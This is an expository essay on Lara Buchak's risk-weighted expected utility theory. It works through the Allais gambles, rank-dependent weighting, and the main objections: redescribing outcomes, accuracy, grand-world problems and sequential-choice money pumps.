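# Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility and the case against the independence axiom

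## What is risk-weighted expected utility, and which axiom does it give up?

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed it in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice in economics and philosophy. Both rules use how much a person values each possible result and how likely she thinks it is. REU also uses her attitude to risk, which determines how much weight the worse results of a gamble get relative to the better ones. The Australian economist John Quiggin had published a rule of the same mathematical form in 1982 as a description of how people choose. Buchak claims that people who choose this way can be fully rational.

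### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A utility is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is or, when the odds aren't known, how strongly the person believes it will happen. A gamble is any option whose outcome depends on something unknown, such as taking a job or buying a lottery ticket. The expected utility (EU) of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an EU of 3. On the standard theory, a rational person prefers whichever gamble has the higher EU.

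In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for using the average rather than some other summary of the possibilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, or axioms, chooses as if she were maximizing EU for some set of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms. Completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

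The fourth is the independence axiom. Suppose one mixture gives lottery L₁ with probability p and lottery L₃ otherwise, and another gives lottery L₂ with probability p and L₃ otherwise. Independence requires that someone like L₁ at least as much as L₂ if and only if she likes the first mixture at least as much as the second, whatever L₃ is and however small p is, as long as p is above zero.

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using a version of the independence axiom for events that he called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, states of the world in which two options give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two bets on a horse race pay the same amount when the favourite wins, a bettor choosing between them can ignore that case. Both versions rest on the idea that only one outcome will happen,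 so the value of an outcome in one state should not depend on what would have happened in another.

### The Allais gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break this requirement. Gamble A gives $1 million for sure. B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, and D an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. Most people prefer A to B, and most also prefer C to D. A draw from a hundred numbered tickets makes the connection between the two choices visible:

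| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to D, and B to C. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer D to C.

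No choice of utilities gets around this. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, sets out the short proof. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If A has a higher EU than B, then u(1) is greater than 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and taking 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

If C has a higher EU than D, then 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) is greater than 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

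0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two lines contradict each other. A theorist can call the popular choices a mistake or redescribe the outcomes (winning nothing after passing up a certain million may be worse than just winning nothing). Buchak instead changes the decision rule.

### Two reasons for caution

Buchak argues that EU conflates two different reasons for playing safe. In her example, Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than a fair coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be certain of $50 than risk getting nothing. Alice's reason concerns the outcomes, while Bob's concerns what Buchak calls a global property, a feature of the whole gamble such as its minimum or its spread.

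EU theory allows only Alice's reason for taking the $50. Someone who maximizes EU and takes the $50 must get more utility from the first $50 than from the second, so her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If Bob maximizes EU, his utility function must have this shape too, whatever he says about his feelings for money.

Even if utility is only a bookkeeping device that need not match anybody's feelings, a utility function curved enough to explain caution over $100 implies absurd caution over thousands. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an EU maximizer with a concave utility function would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Many people have the first preference, but hardly anybody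 has the second.

Buchak's remedy is to represent Bob's kind of caution in a separate part of the formula instead of in the utility function.

### From EU to REU

The formula is easiest to understand through a second method of computing EU, which gives the same total as multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. This method starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the chooser will get at least that. It then adds the gain in utility from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well, and continues in the same way up to the best outcome.

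Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, works this through for a man deciding between a risky start-up and a dull, stable job. The stable job has utility 4. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6) and amazingly well with probability 0.01 (utility 7). He is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 beyond that, and a 1% chance of the final 1:

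EU = 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

An EU maximizer joins the start-up by a hair.

REU differs only in the weights. Each gain now counts in proportion to r of its probability, where r is the chooser's risk function. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, with Pᵢ the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

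The function r is non-decreasing and maps numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. When r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. A person with a convex r, such as r(p) = p², is risk-avoidant. The less likely a gain is, the more she discounts it relative to its probability. A person with a concave r, such as r(p) = √p, is risk-inclined.

For the risk-avoidant man with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so he takes the stable job, which is worth 4. With r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88 and he chooses it. All three versions of him agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but they weight the outcomes differently. Regrouping the sum by outcome under r(p) = p² gives failure a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, though its probability is 0.2, and gives the two best outcomes a combined weight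 of 0.09, though their combined probability is 0.3.

If Bob values money linearly and r(p) = p², the coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to him, so he takes the $50. He also avoids the problem Rabin identified. Taking each gamble by itself, he refuses a coin flip that risks $100 to gain $110, but accepts one that risks $1,000 if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

Risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate the Allais preferences for A over B and C over D. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². A is worth 1. B gives a 99% chance of gaining at least 1 and a 10% chance of gaining 1 more, so it is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and D is worth 0.0121. With the same utilities, an EU maximizer would pick B, at 1.09, over A.

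With this r, any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 produces the same pattern. By Buchak's algebra, the pattern requires r(0.11) − r(0.10) to be smaller than 1 − r(0.99), so the last percentage point before certainty has to matter more than the step from 10% to 11%. Buchak adds that the Allais choices maximize REU only if r is convex, which is a stronger claim than her inequality supports. A function that is steep near both 0 and 1 and flat in between can also satisfy the inequality, and economists originally used a function of this kind.

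### What Quiggin solved in 1982

The idea of weighting probabilities had been around since at least the 1940s, usually in a form that multiplies each outcome's utility by a weight that depends only on that outcome's probability. This form fails because it can favor a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than the alternative whatever happens. Suppose the weight is p² and a coin flip gives either an outcome worth 10 or one worth 11. The flip scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.25. A sure 9 scores 1² × 9 = 9, even though it is worse than the flip however the coin lands.

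Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, traces the trouble to the merging of two outcomes. As the better prize falls from 11 towards 10, the score falls from 5.25 towards 5, as it should. But when the prizes become equal, there is a single outcome with probability 1 and the score jumps to 10, so making the gamble worse has nearly doubled its score. Weights that exaggerate small probabilities produce the opposite error. With √p, a coin flip between 9 and 10 scores about 13.4 and beats a sure 10.

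Quiggin (2022), in *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, recalls meeting the problem in a model that Jagdish Handa published in 1977. Many readers sent the *Journal of Political Economy* comments pointing out the error, including Quiggin, then a civil servant at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics in Canberra who was working on an honours thesis. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a similar weighting in their prospect theory of 1979, and added an "editing" stage in which the chooser discards dominated options before evaluating the rest.

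Quiggin solved this by letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. He imagined a worker whose income will fall somewhere between $20,000.01 and $21,000, with every cent equally likely, and who also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. An income of exactly $20,439.72 is as likely as the million, yet it seems odd to give both the same weight. As in the REU formula, the function applies to the probability of doing at least this well. An outcome's weight is the function's value at that probability minus its value at the probability of doing better. The weights then always add up to 1, and the coin flip between 10 and 11 is worth 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 10.25, more than the sure 10. Working up from the worst outcome instead of down from the best makes no substantive difference, since, as Wakker notes, a function φ for one method corresponds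 to 1 − φ(1 − p) for the other.

Quiggin called his theory anticipated utility. His axioms kept completeness, dominance and continuity, but limited independence to 50–50 mixtures of gambles with their outcomes in rank order. As a result, the function had to give a probability of one half a weight of exactly one half. A coin flip is then worth the average of its two utilities, so the theory cannot represent Bob's preferences. The restriction also excludes r(p) = p² and every other strictly convex risk function, since they all put r(½) below ½. Anticipated utility could still account for the Allais choices because Quiggin had in mind people who overweight both the best and the worst outcomes.

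Later versions dropped the restriction. Quiggin acknowledges that the 1982 derivation also contained mistakes. One of his axioms was too weak to guarantee that the weighting function always increases or that it stays below 1. Quiggin and Wakker showed in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994) that a minor change to the axioms yields a correct theorem.

Economists call theories of this form rank-dependent utility, and others appeared within a few years. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 treats utility as linear in money and represents attitudes to risk entirely through the weights. David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility of 1989 assigns weights directly to events, for cases where people have no definite probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory of 1992 applies rank-dependent weights to gains and losses measured from a reference point.

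Buchak added two things to the earlier theories of Quiggin and Schmeidler. First, REU uses the person's own degrees of belief as probabilities and applies a separate function, r, to them. Quiggin took probabilities as given, and Schmeidler's weights do not separate what a person believes from how she treats risk. Buchak suggests thinking of REU as a "subjective" anticipated utility. Second, Buchak claims that a person with definite values and beliefs still has to decide how far to trade a secure minimum against a chance of something better, and that rationality permits several answers, including r(p) = p.

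### The representation theorem

That claim needs a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, which Buchak supplies by combining a 1992 theorem by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler with a 2003 theorem by Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker. She keeps many of the standard axioms. Preferences must still be complete and transitive. They must also respect dominance, which means that a gamble at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better in some state that matters. She also keeps continuity conditions and a technical assumption that there are enough outcomes to compare.

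The change comes in an axiom about tradeoffs, which plays the part in this theorem that independence and the sure-thing principle play in the older ones. Suppose a person will accept $20 less if a coin lands tails in exchange for $10 more if it lands heads. Such exchanges reveal how much she values the sums involved. EU theorists require that if going from $0 to $10 and going from $100 to $110 make up for the same loss in one setting, they do so in every setting. Buchak gives four comparisons that break this rule. The right-hand columns show what the gambles are worth to someone who values money linearly and has r(½) = ⅓:

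| First gamble (heads / tails) | Second gamble (heads / tails) | Value of first | Value of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $150 | $0 / $170 | $56.67 | $56.67 |
| $110 / $150 | $100 / $170 | $123.33 | $123.33 |
| $10 / $50 | $0 / $70 | $23.33 | $23.33 |
| $110 / $50 | $100 / $70 | $70 | $80 |

In the first three rows, heads is the worse side of the coin, and $10 more there makes up for $20 less on tails. In the last row, tails is the worse side, so the same exchange takes money from the worse outcome and adds it to the better one. Buchak compares the exchange to taking $20 from a rich person to give $10 to a poor one. Someone might approve of that and still object to taking $20 from the poor person to give $10 to the rich one.

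Her weaker axiom, comonotonic tradeoff consistency, requires consistency only among gambles that order the states the same way. Two gambles are comonotonic if no state is better than another under the first gamble and worse than it under the second. The first three rows must therefore agree with one another, but the fourth may differ. REU keeps independence within each ordering of the states but gives it up across orderings. In *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, Wakker (1996) found that the difference between the full sure-thing principle and its comonotonic version is exactly what separates EU from the rank-dependent theories.

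The table could also describe a pessimist who believes that whichever side is worse for her has a two-thirds chance of coming up. Buchak guards against this reading with an axiom called strong comparative probability. If someone would rather receive the better of two prizes if one event happens than if another does, she must keep that preference when the prizes or the rest of the gamble change. Together with the other axioms, this gives her a single stable probability for each event, here one half for each side of the coin, and Buchak takes that number to be her belief. Taking it that way is partly a decision about interpretation, since a pessimist who inflated the odds by the same formula would make the same choices.

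If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function and exactly one risk function fit them, along with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. So although Alice and Bob look the same when offered $50 or a coin flip, we can tell them apart once we know enough of their other choices. The theorem also narrows the dispute with EU theorists to whether rationality requires consistent tradeoffs across all gambles or only across those that order the states the same way.

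### Infinite weights

In a limiting case of Buchak's formula, the maximin rule, r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 and only the worst outcome matters. Someone who follows this rule is indifferent between two gambles with the same minimum, even if one is better everywhere else. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, avoids this by letting the weights run over any interval of real numbers instead of 0 to 1. A finite interval only rescales the weights, so every comparison stays the same, but an infinite one gives new rules. With r(p) = −log(1 − p), the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the gamble with the higher minimum is always preferred. When the minimums are equal, the preference depends on the remaining outcomes, each of which has a positive finite weight.

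Two choosers can therefore agree on putting the minimum first and still differ in how cautious they are. Easwaran compares a coin flip between 2 and 0 with a gamble that gives 2, x or 0 with a third of a chance each. An EU maximizer is indifferent when x is 1. A chooser with the logarithmic function is indifferent when x is about 0.830, and one with r(p) = tan(πp/2), which also goes to infinity at 1, is indifferent when x is about 0.732. Allowing an outcome to have infinite weight means giving up two of Buchak's axioms, preference richness and small event continuity, which together rule it out. Putting infinite weight on both the best and the worst outcome means giving up completeness as well, because the rule does not rank two gambles when one has the higher maximum and the other the higher minimum.

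## Is it rational to give worse outcomes extra weight?

Buchak's case for permitting risk-avoidance starts from the view that decision theory takes a person's ends as given and asks which means they should choose. She argues that the person's utilities and probabilities don't settle this choice on their own. When one option guarantees something they like fairly well and another offers a chance of something they would like much more, they still have to decide how much the guarantee matters.

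An agent who maximizes expected utility (EU) still decides how much weight to give worse outcomes, by setting her risk function to r(p) = p. EU theorists hold that everyone must set it this way. Buchak replies that rational people can differ in their utility functions and beliefs, and she claims that they can differ in their risk functions too. Two people who both want as much money as possible may pursue it differently, one by improving the worst possible outcome and the other by improving the best.

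Many decision theorists will object that utilities have no meaning apart from choices. In the standard theory, to say that $50 is halfway in value between $0 and $100 for someone means that she is indifferent between $50 and a coin flip for $100. Once her utilities are fixed, she has no separate decision to make about risk. Buchak can answer that her theorem measures utility differently, through tradeoffs among gambles that order the states the same way, which leaves room for a separate attitude to risk. But this answer will persuade only those who already find her axioms at least as plausible as the standard ones. The argument is easier to accept if one thinks strength of desire is a real psychological quantity.

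Even if everyone must answer this question, it doesn't follow that more than one answer is permissible. Buchak defends that further claim mostly by trying to rebut, in the last part of her book, each argument that only EU maximizers are rational. She also has some positive evidence. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) cites experiments from 1968 in which Kenneth MacCrimmon gave participants the Allais problem and then asked which of two written justifications was more logical. In the first experiment, 40% made the Allais choices and 80% preferred the justification for them. In the second, about 40% made the choices and 50% preferred the justification. Buchak notes that people treat intransitive preferences as mistakes to correct but tend to stand by the reasoning behind the Allais choices. However, a substantial share of MacCrimmon's participants came round to the EU answer after discussing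 it with the experimenter.

### What dominance leaves open

Everyone in the debate accepts dominance, and REU respects it. The sure-thing principle can look like dominance applied to parts of a gamble, since it implies that if one part is better and the rest is identical, the whole is better.

The Allais tickets show how the two differ. We can use the utilities 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p² again, and start with only tickets 1 to 11. A and D pay $1 million on all eleven, while B and C pay $5 million on ten of them and nothing on one. If those eleven tickets were the whole lottery, the risk-avoidant chooser would take the riskier option, because it would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the sure $1 million. She also takes it when the other 89 tickets pay nothing, so she prefers C to D. When the other 89 pay $1 million, she refuses it and prefers A to B.

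Dominance doesn't forbid this, since ticket 1 pays more under A than under B. Dominance compares outcomes, which have fixed values for the chooser, but a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million is only part of a gamble. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak denies that such a part has a fixed value as a means, because what it contributes depends on the rest of the gamble. For example, a single blank ticket lowers the minimum from $1 million to nothing if all the other tickets pay $1 million, but doesn't change it if the others are blank too.

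An expected utility theorist can argue that, because only one ticket will be drawn, the others can't affect what this part of the gamble is worth. Buchak would say that this assumes the point at issue, because the two theories disagree about whether parts of equal value are interchangeable. Her reply seems right, and it means the sure-thing principle needs a defence of its own, though the principle may still be true.

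### Redescribing the outcomes

Another way to defend EU is to accept the risk-avoidant person's preferences but deny that they conflict with EU. Perhaps "$0 as the result of B" is a different outcome from "$0 as the result of C", and she maximizes EU once outcomes are distinguished in this way.

Buchak's objection is a dilemma. In the first case, the finer outcomes can have any utilities. Each outcome belongs to only one gamble, so the only constraint on its utility is that the gamble's average must equal the gamble's value. If Bob values a coin flip at 25, he might assign its outcomes utilities of 0 and 50 and think the odds are even, or assign them 0 and 250 and think the better side has a 10% chance. We could then learn nothing from his choices about what he believes or wants. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation.

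The alternative is to constrain the utilities. An obvious constraint sets each outcome's redescribed utility equal to its contribution to the gamble's REU divided by its probability. But when two outcomes tie, either can be ranked lower, and therule gives different utilities depending on the order. Suppose a gamble gives utility 3 with probability 0.3, utility 5 in two separate events with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and utility 6 with probability 0.4. With r(p) = p², ranking the 0.2 event below the 0.1 event gives them redescribed utilities of 6 and 4.5 respectively, while the reverse order gives 5 and 6.5.

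Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, found a way through. He merges tied outcomes before doing the division, since their joint contribution is the same in either order. Here they contribute 1.65 between them with a total probability of 0.3, so each gets 5.5. In general, he multiplies the utility that an outcome x would have as a sure thing by

[r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)] ÷ probability of x.

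This constraint removes the proliferation, and anyone who satisfies Buchak's axioms maximizes expected utility over outcomes redescribed in this way. Pettigrew (2015) concludes in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He and Buchak permit the same preferences, including the Allais choices, but disagree about what makes them rational.

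Buchak also objected that redescription blurs means and ends, because it attaches utility to an outcome together with the act that produced it. Pettigrew answers with a case based on Bernard Williams's work in ethics. A person may reasonably think it worse to kill someone herself than for someone else to kill that person. If she may care about how an outcome came about in that case, Pettigrew sees no reason to forbid it in gambles over money.

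Buchak's better objection is numerical. Take the gamble above with the tied outcomes merged, so that it gives utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its REU is 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14. The redescribed utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, which also average to 4.14, but the best outcome now has the lowest score. Perhaps that is tolerable, because "6 as the result of this gamble" needn't be as good as 6 for sure. The trouble is that utility has no natural zero. Subtracting the same number from all the original utilities leaves the person's preferences as they were, yet it reorders the redescribed outcomes:

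| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Redescribed utilities | Redescribed ranking, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

All three rows describe the same person with the same preferences among gambles. If there is a fact about how she ranks the finer outcomes, the redescribed utilities can't be measuring it.

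The table also counts against Pettigrew's explanation of the numbers. He suggests that a risk-averse person values the worst outcome more when it comes from a gamble than when she gets it for sure, because the gamble gave her a chance of more. Its value does rise in the first row, from 3 to 5.1, but it falls in the last row, from −2 to −3.4. His method reproduces her choices, but the numbers it assigns to the redescribed outcomes don't measure how much she values them.

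### Estimates and rankings

In his second argument, Pettigrew treats the value a person assigns to an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. He proves that for anyone who departs from expected utility theory, there is an expected utility maximizer whose estimates, taken together, are closer to the truth in every state.

Buchak illustrates this with a fair coin and three options: a bet that pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, a bet that pays 0 on heads and 100 on tails, and no bet, worth 50. An EU maximizer values all three at 50. A risk-avoidant person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25. If the coin lands heads, the EU maximizer's squared error is 2,500 on each bet, while the risk-avoidant person's is 5,625 on the first and 625 on the second. Both people also assign probability 0.5 to each side of the coin, which adds 0.5 to their total error. The total is 5,000.5 for the EU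 maximizer and 6,250.5 for the risk-avoidant person, and each person's total is the same if the coin lands tails.

The argument depends heavily on squaring the errors, which penalizes one large miss more than two moderate ones. If errors are measured by plain distance instead, the two people tie at 100 each. Buchak's main reply is that choosing requires ranking the options, not estimating what each will yield. The risk-avoidant person declines to bet, and no other option dominates declining. If she did want estimates, she would care more about being accurate where things go badly. Buchak concedes, however, that an REU maximizer can't regard the values she assigns as attempts at accuracy in the ordinary sense, where an error counts the same whether the true value is high or low.

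### A million dollars is itself a gamble

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a problem for the example that did most to motivate REU. People want $1 million for what it will do for their lives, and that is uncertain. The winner may fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, or her life may go better than she expected. So even gamble A is a gamble over how her life turns out.

An EU maximizer can treat the million as a single outcome, give it the average utility of the lives it might lead to, and get the same answer as if she had listed them all, but an REU maximizer can get a different answer. Thoma and Weisberg's example is a gamble that gives 0, 1 or 2 with a one-third chance of each. With r(p) = p², its REU is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Suppose we lump the two lower outcomes together as a coin flip between 0 and 1, which has an REU of 1/4. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of 1/4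 and a one-third chance of 2 has an REU of only 4/9. The EU is 1 either way, but the REU changes because it is sensitive to the worst outcome and its probability, and lumping changes both.

Buchak accepts that her rule therefore applies to the grand-world problem, whose outcomes include everything the person cares about. The Allais choices as usually presented are a small-world problem. To turn them into a grand-world problem, Thoma and Weisberg assume that the utility of a person's future life follows a bell curve. The curve is centered on 0 if she wins nothing, on 1 if she wins $1 million and on 2 if she wins $5 million, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is now worth 0.887 and B 0.900. C is still worth more than D, at −0.073 against −0.079. The risk-avoidant person therefore chooses B and C, as an EU maximizer would.

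We can explain the reversal using the fact that, when r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. When both plays give the same prize, life's uncertainty pulls the worse result about 0.113 below the center of the curve on average. Both plays always give the same prize under A, but only about 80% of the time under B. When the prizes differ, the play with the smaller prize is nearly always the worse one, so life's uncertainty hardly matters. The uncertainty therefore lowers A's REU by about 0.113 and B's by only about 0.090, which more than erases A's original lead of 0.0099.

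The same arithmetic applies to Bob, who was cautious enough to value a coin flip for $100 at $25 less than a sure $50. Suppose his finances for the year already vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000, independently of the coin. The flip's risk then lowers its value to him by about 7 cents. He would still choose the $50, but he would take the flip if the prize went up by 25 cents.

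How much certainty about life would restore the Allais pattern? With r(p) = p² the standard deviation has to be below about 0.089. Thoma and Weisberg also tried other exponents x in r(p) = pˣ:

| Standard deviation | Exponents that give both A over B and C over D |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | from 2.05 to almost 2.9 |
| 0.15 | some range between 2.2 and 2.7 |
| 0.19 | some range between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 0.20 | none found |

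Raising the exponent makes A more attractive relative to B, but it also makes D more attractive relative to C, and at 0.20 D overtakes C before A overtakes B. High exponents are also implausible. With r(p) = p³, someone who values money linearly would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $699.

Small standard deviations are no more believable. At 0.1, the chance that life with the million turns out no better than the life she expected without it is less than 1 in 10²². Thoma and Weisberg also let the standard deviation shrink as the prize grows, since money might make life more predictable. The Allais pattern reappeared only for very specific combinations. Allais preferences are common, so an explanation that requires such specific combinations is a poor one. Thoma and Weisberg don't rule out that other curves or risk functions would do better.

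### Buchak's replies

Buchak first adjusts the model by lowering the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3, because she thinks it is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people. She also replaces the symmetrical bell curves with lopsided ones. Life with a million will probably be great, with a small and shrinking chance of being much worse, while life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being great. With these changes and r(p) = p², the Allais pattern returns at a spread she gives as 0.17. There is now a 0.3% chance that life with the million falls below 0.5, the midpoint between the two centers.

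Her critics replied in 2020 that this rests on a technical mistake. The 0.17 is a scale parameter, which equals the standard deviation only when the curve is symmetrical. Skewing the curve narrows it, so the true standard deviation is about 0.106, almost the value Buchak had agreed was implausibly small. Her model implies about a 3 in 10 million chance that life with the million is no better than the life expected without it. One of the critics put his own risk of dying prematurely in the coming year at roughly 4,000 times that. The critics also saw no reason to skew the curve, since money makes the best lives more likely as well as the worst ones less likely.

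Buchak also replies that people should take thought experiments at face value. Someone who is asked whether to divert a runaway trolley and answers that he would jump onto the tracks himself hasn't accepted the set-up. Likewise, people facing the Allais choices are supposed to treat the million as good in itself and ignore what might go wrong afterwards. People who choose A do talk as if it carried no risk, and experimenters have found the same pattern with grades and health, which are closer to being ends in themselves. If people really face the simple choices, their reasoning is sound and REU captures it, but if they face the complicated ones, they are misapplying good reasoning.

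This preserves the Allais choices as evidence about what can count as a reason, but it has a serious drawback. Nobody ever faces the simple version, because even a prize that is good in itself only adds to a life full of other risks. The 2020 rejoinder argues that if people reason the same way in both versions and are wrong in the real one, it is unclear why we should trust their intuition about the imaginary one. Buchak set out to defend ordinary cautious choosers, but now has to say that they are usually making a mistake. As Thoma and Weisberg point out, she also allows in her book that, on plausible assumptions, EU and REU maximizers make much the same choices in grand-world problems. This doesn't refute her claim that rationality permits different attitudes to risk, but it suggests that the permission matters less in everyday decisions than the examples imply, and matters mainly where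 the stakes are large compared with everything else that is uncertain.

### Other explanations of the Allais choices

The philosopher James Joyce doubts that the Allais choices call for a new theory. As Buchak reports his view, they can come from two irrational habits: weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, and letting the wording of a problem determine what counts as a loss. Buchak agrees that this explains some people's choices. She cites a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes, in which 14 of 38 participants showed the Allais pattern. Seven of these 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed them.

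People whose reasons are like Buchak's have an alternative to REU. *Rational risk‐aversion* (Williamson and Bottomley 2024) defends weighted-linear utility theory instead, partly because an REU maximizer who is indifferent between two options may not be indifferent between taking one of them and letting chance pick.

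## Does a risk-weighted agent choose badly over a series of decisions?

A risk-avoidant person's preference between two gambles can reverse when she learns more about how they will turn out. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the Allais prizes, she prefers A to B before the draw, by 1 to 0.9901. If she then learns that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, she prefers B, by 1.653 to 1. This news can't reverse an EU maximizer's preference, because the other 89 tickets pay $1 million under either gamble and so never affected her comparison.

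Buchak's critics argue that such reversals make an REU maximizer plan badly. If they are right, there is a non-circular reason to obey the sure-thing principle.

### Three ways of choosing over time

How much harm a reversal does depends on how a person treats her future choices. A naive chooser follows her present preferences at each step without predicting her later ones. A sophisticated chooser starts from the last decision, works out what she will prefer when she gets there, and treats that as fixed when she decides what to do now. A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the start, picks the best and carries it out, even if she later prefers something else.

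A naive agent can be exploited. Suppose B comes with a bonus of 0.005 units of utility on every ticket. That raises its value to 0.9951, which is still below A's, so she picks A. A bookie then tells her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven and offers to swap A for B with the bonus, for a fee of 0.002. If it is among the eleven, she values the swap at far more than the fee, and if it isn't, the swap still gains her 0.005. She pays in both cases, though she could have chosen B with its bonus at the start for nothing. Briggs (2015) describes this scheme in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, and Buchak agrees that anyone who falls for it is irrational.

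### Refusing free information

Briggs argues in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that a sophisticated agent, who foresees the switch, also does badly. Before she chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven and to add 0.005 to whatever she ends up with. She foresees that she will take B if she learns that it is. Accepting therefore gives her B plus the bonus, worth 0.9951, while refusing lets her take A, worth 1, so she refuses. Yet accepting and then taking A would have left her 0.005 better off whichever ticket won. She would refuse any bonus below 0.0099, and if she were going to get the information anyway, she would pay up to that much to avoid it.

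In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a money pump for an agent with the Allais preferences, a series of offers that leads her to pay outright for something she could have kept for free. A coin toss decides whether she will hold D (heads) or B (tails). If she pays a small fee before the toss, say 0.002, she receives no further offers. If she doesn't, a trader will offer after the toss to swap her D for C, or her B for A, for a fee of 0.004. She prefers C to D by 0.0079 and A to B by 0.0099, so she knows she will accept the swap either way.

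Before the coin lands, however, the swaps gain her nothing. An even chance of C or A gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does an even chance of D or B. The swaps would only cost her 0.004, so she pays 0.002 now to stop herself from making them. She could have kept her original position for free by refusing every offer.

Buchak replies that the answer depends on what a person is. On one view, a person is a series of momentary selves, each of which chooses alone. The earlier self can accept the bonus, but she can't make the later self take A. She can only influence the later self as she might influence another person, by setting up penalties or removing options. So neither self ever had the option of accepting the bonus and then taking A. Buchak compares this to paying full price for a baseball ticket, which isn't a mistake if you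 don't have access to the discount coupon.

Briggs had anticipated this and insisted that a plan can be available even if it isn't available at any single time, because the agent can perform every action in it. Buchak answers that an agent who treats her later choices as fixed has the same reason to count only what she can do now as an option. Buchak imagines the agent's two selves as two people, one who doesn't know about the ticket and one who does. Both would gain if the first accepted and the second took A. But the second would take B, so the first refuses. Game theorists usually call such a result unfortunate without calling either player irrational.

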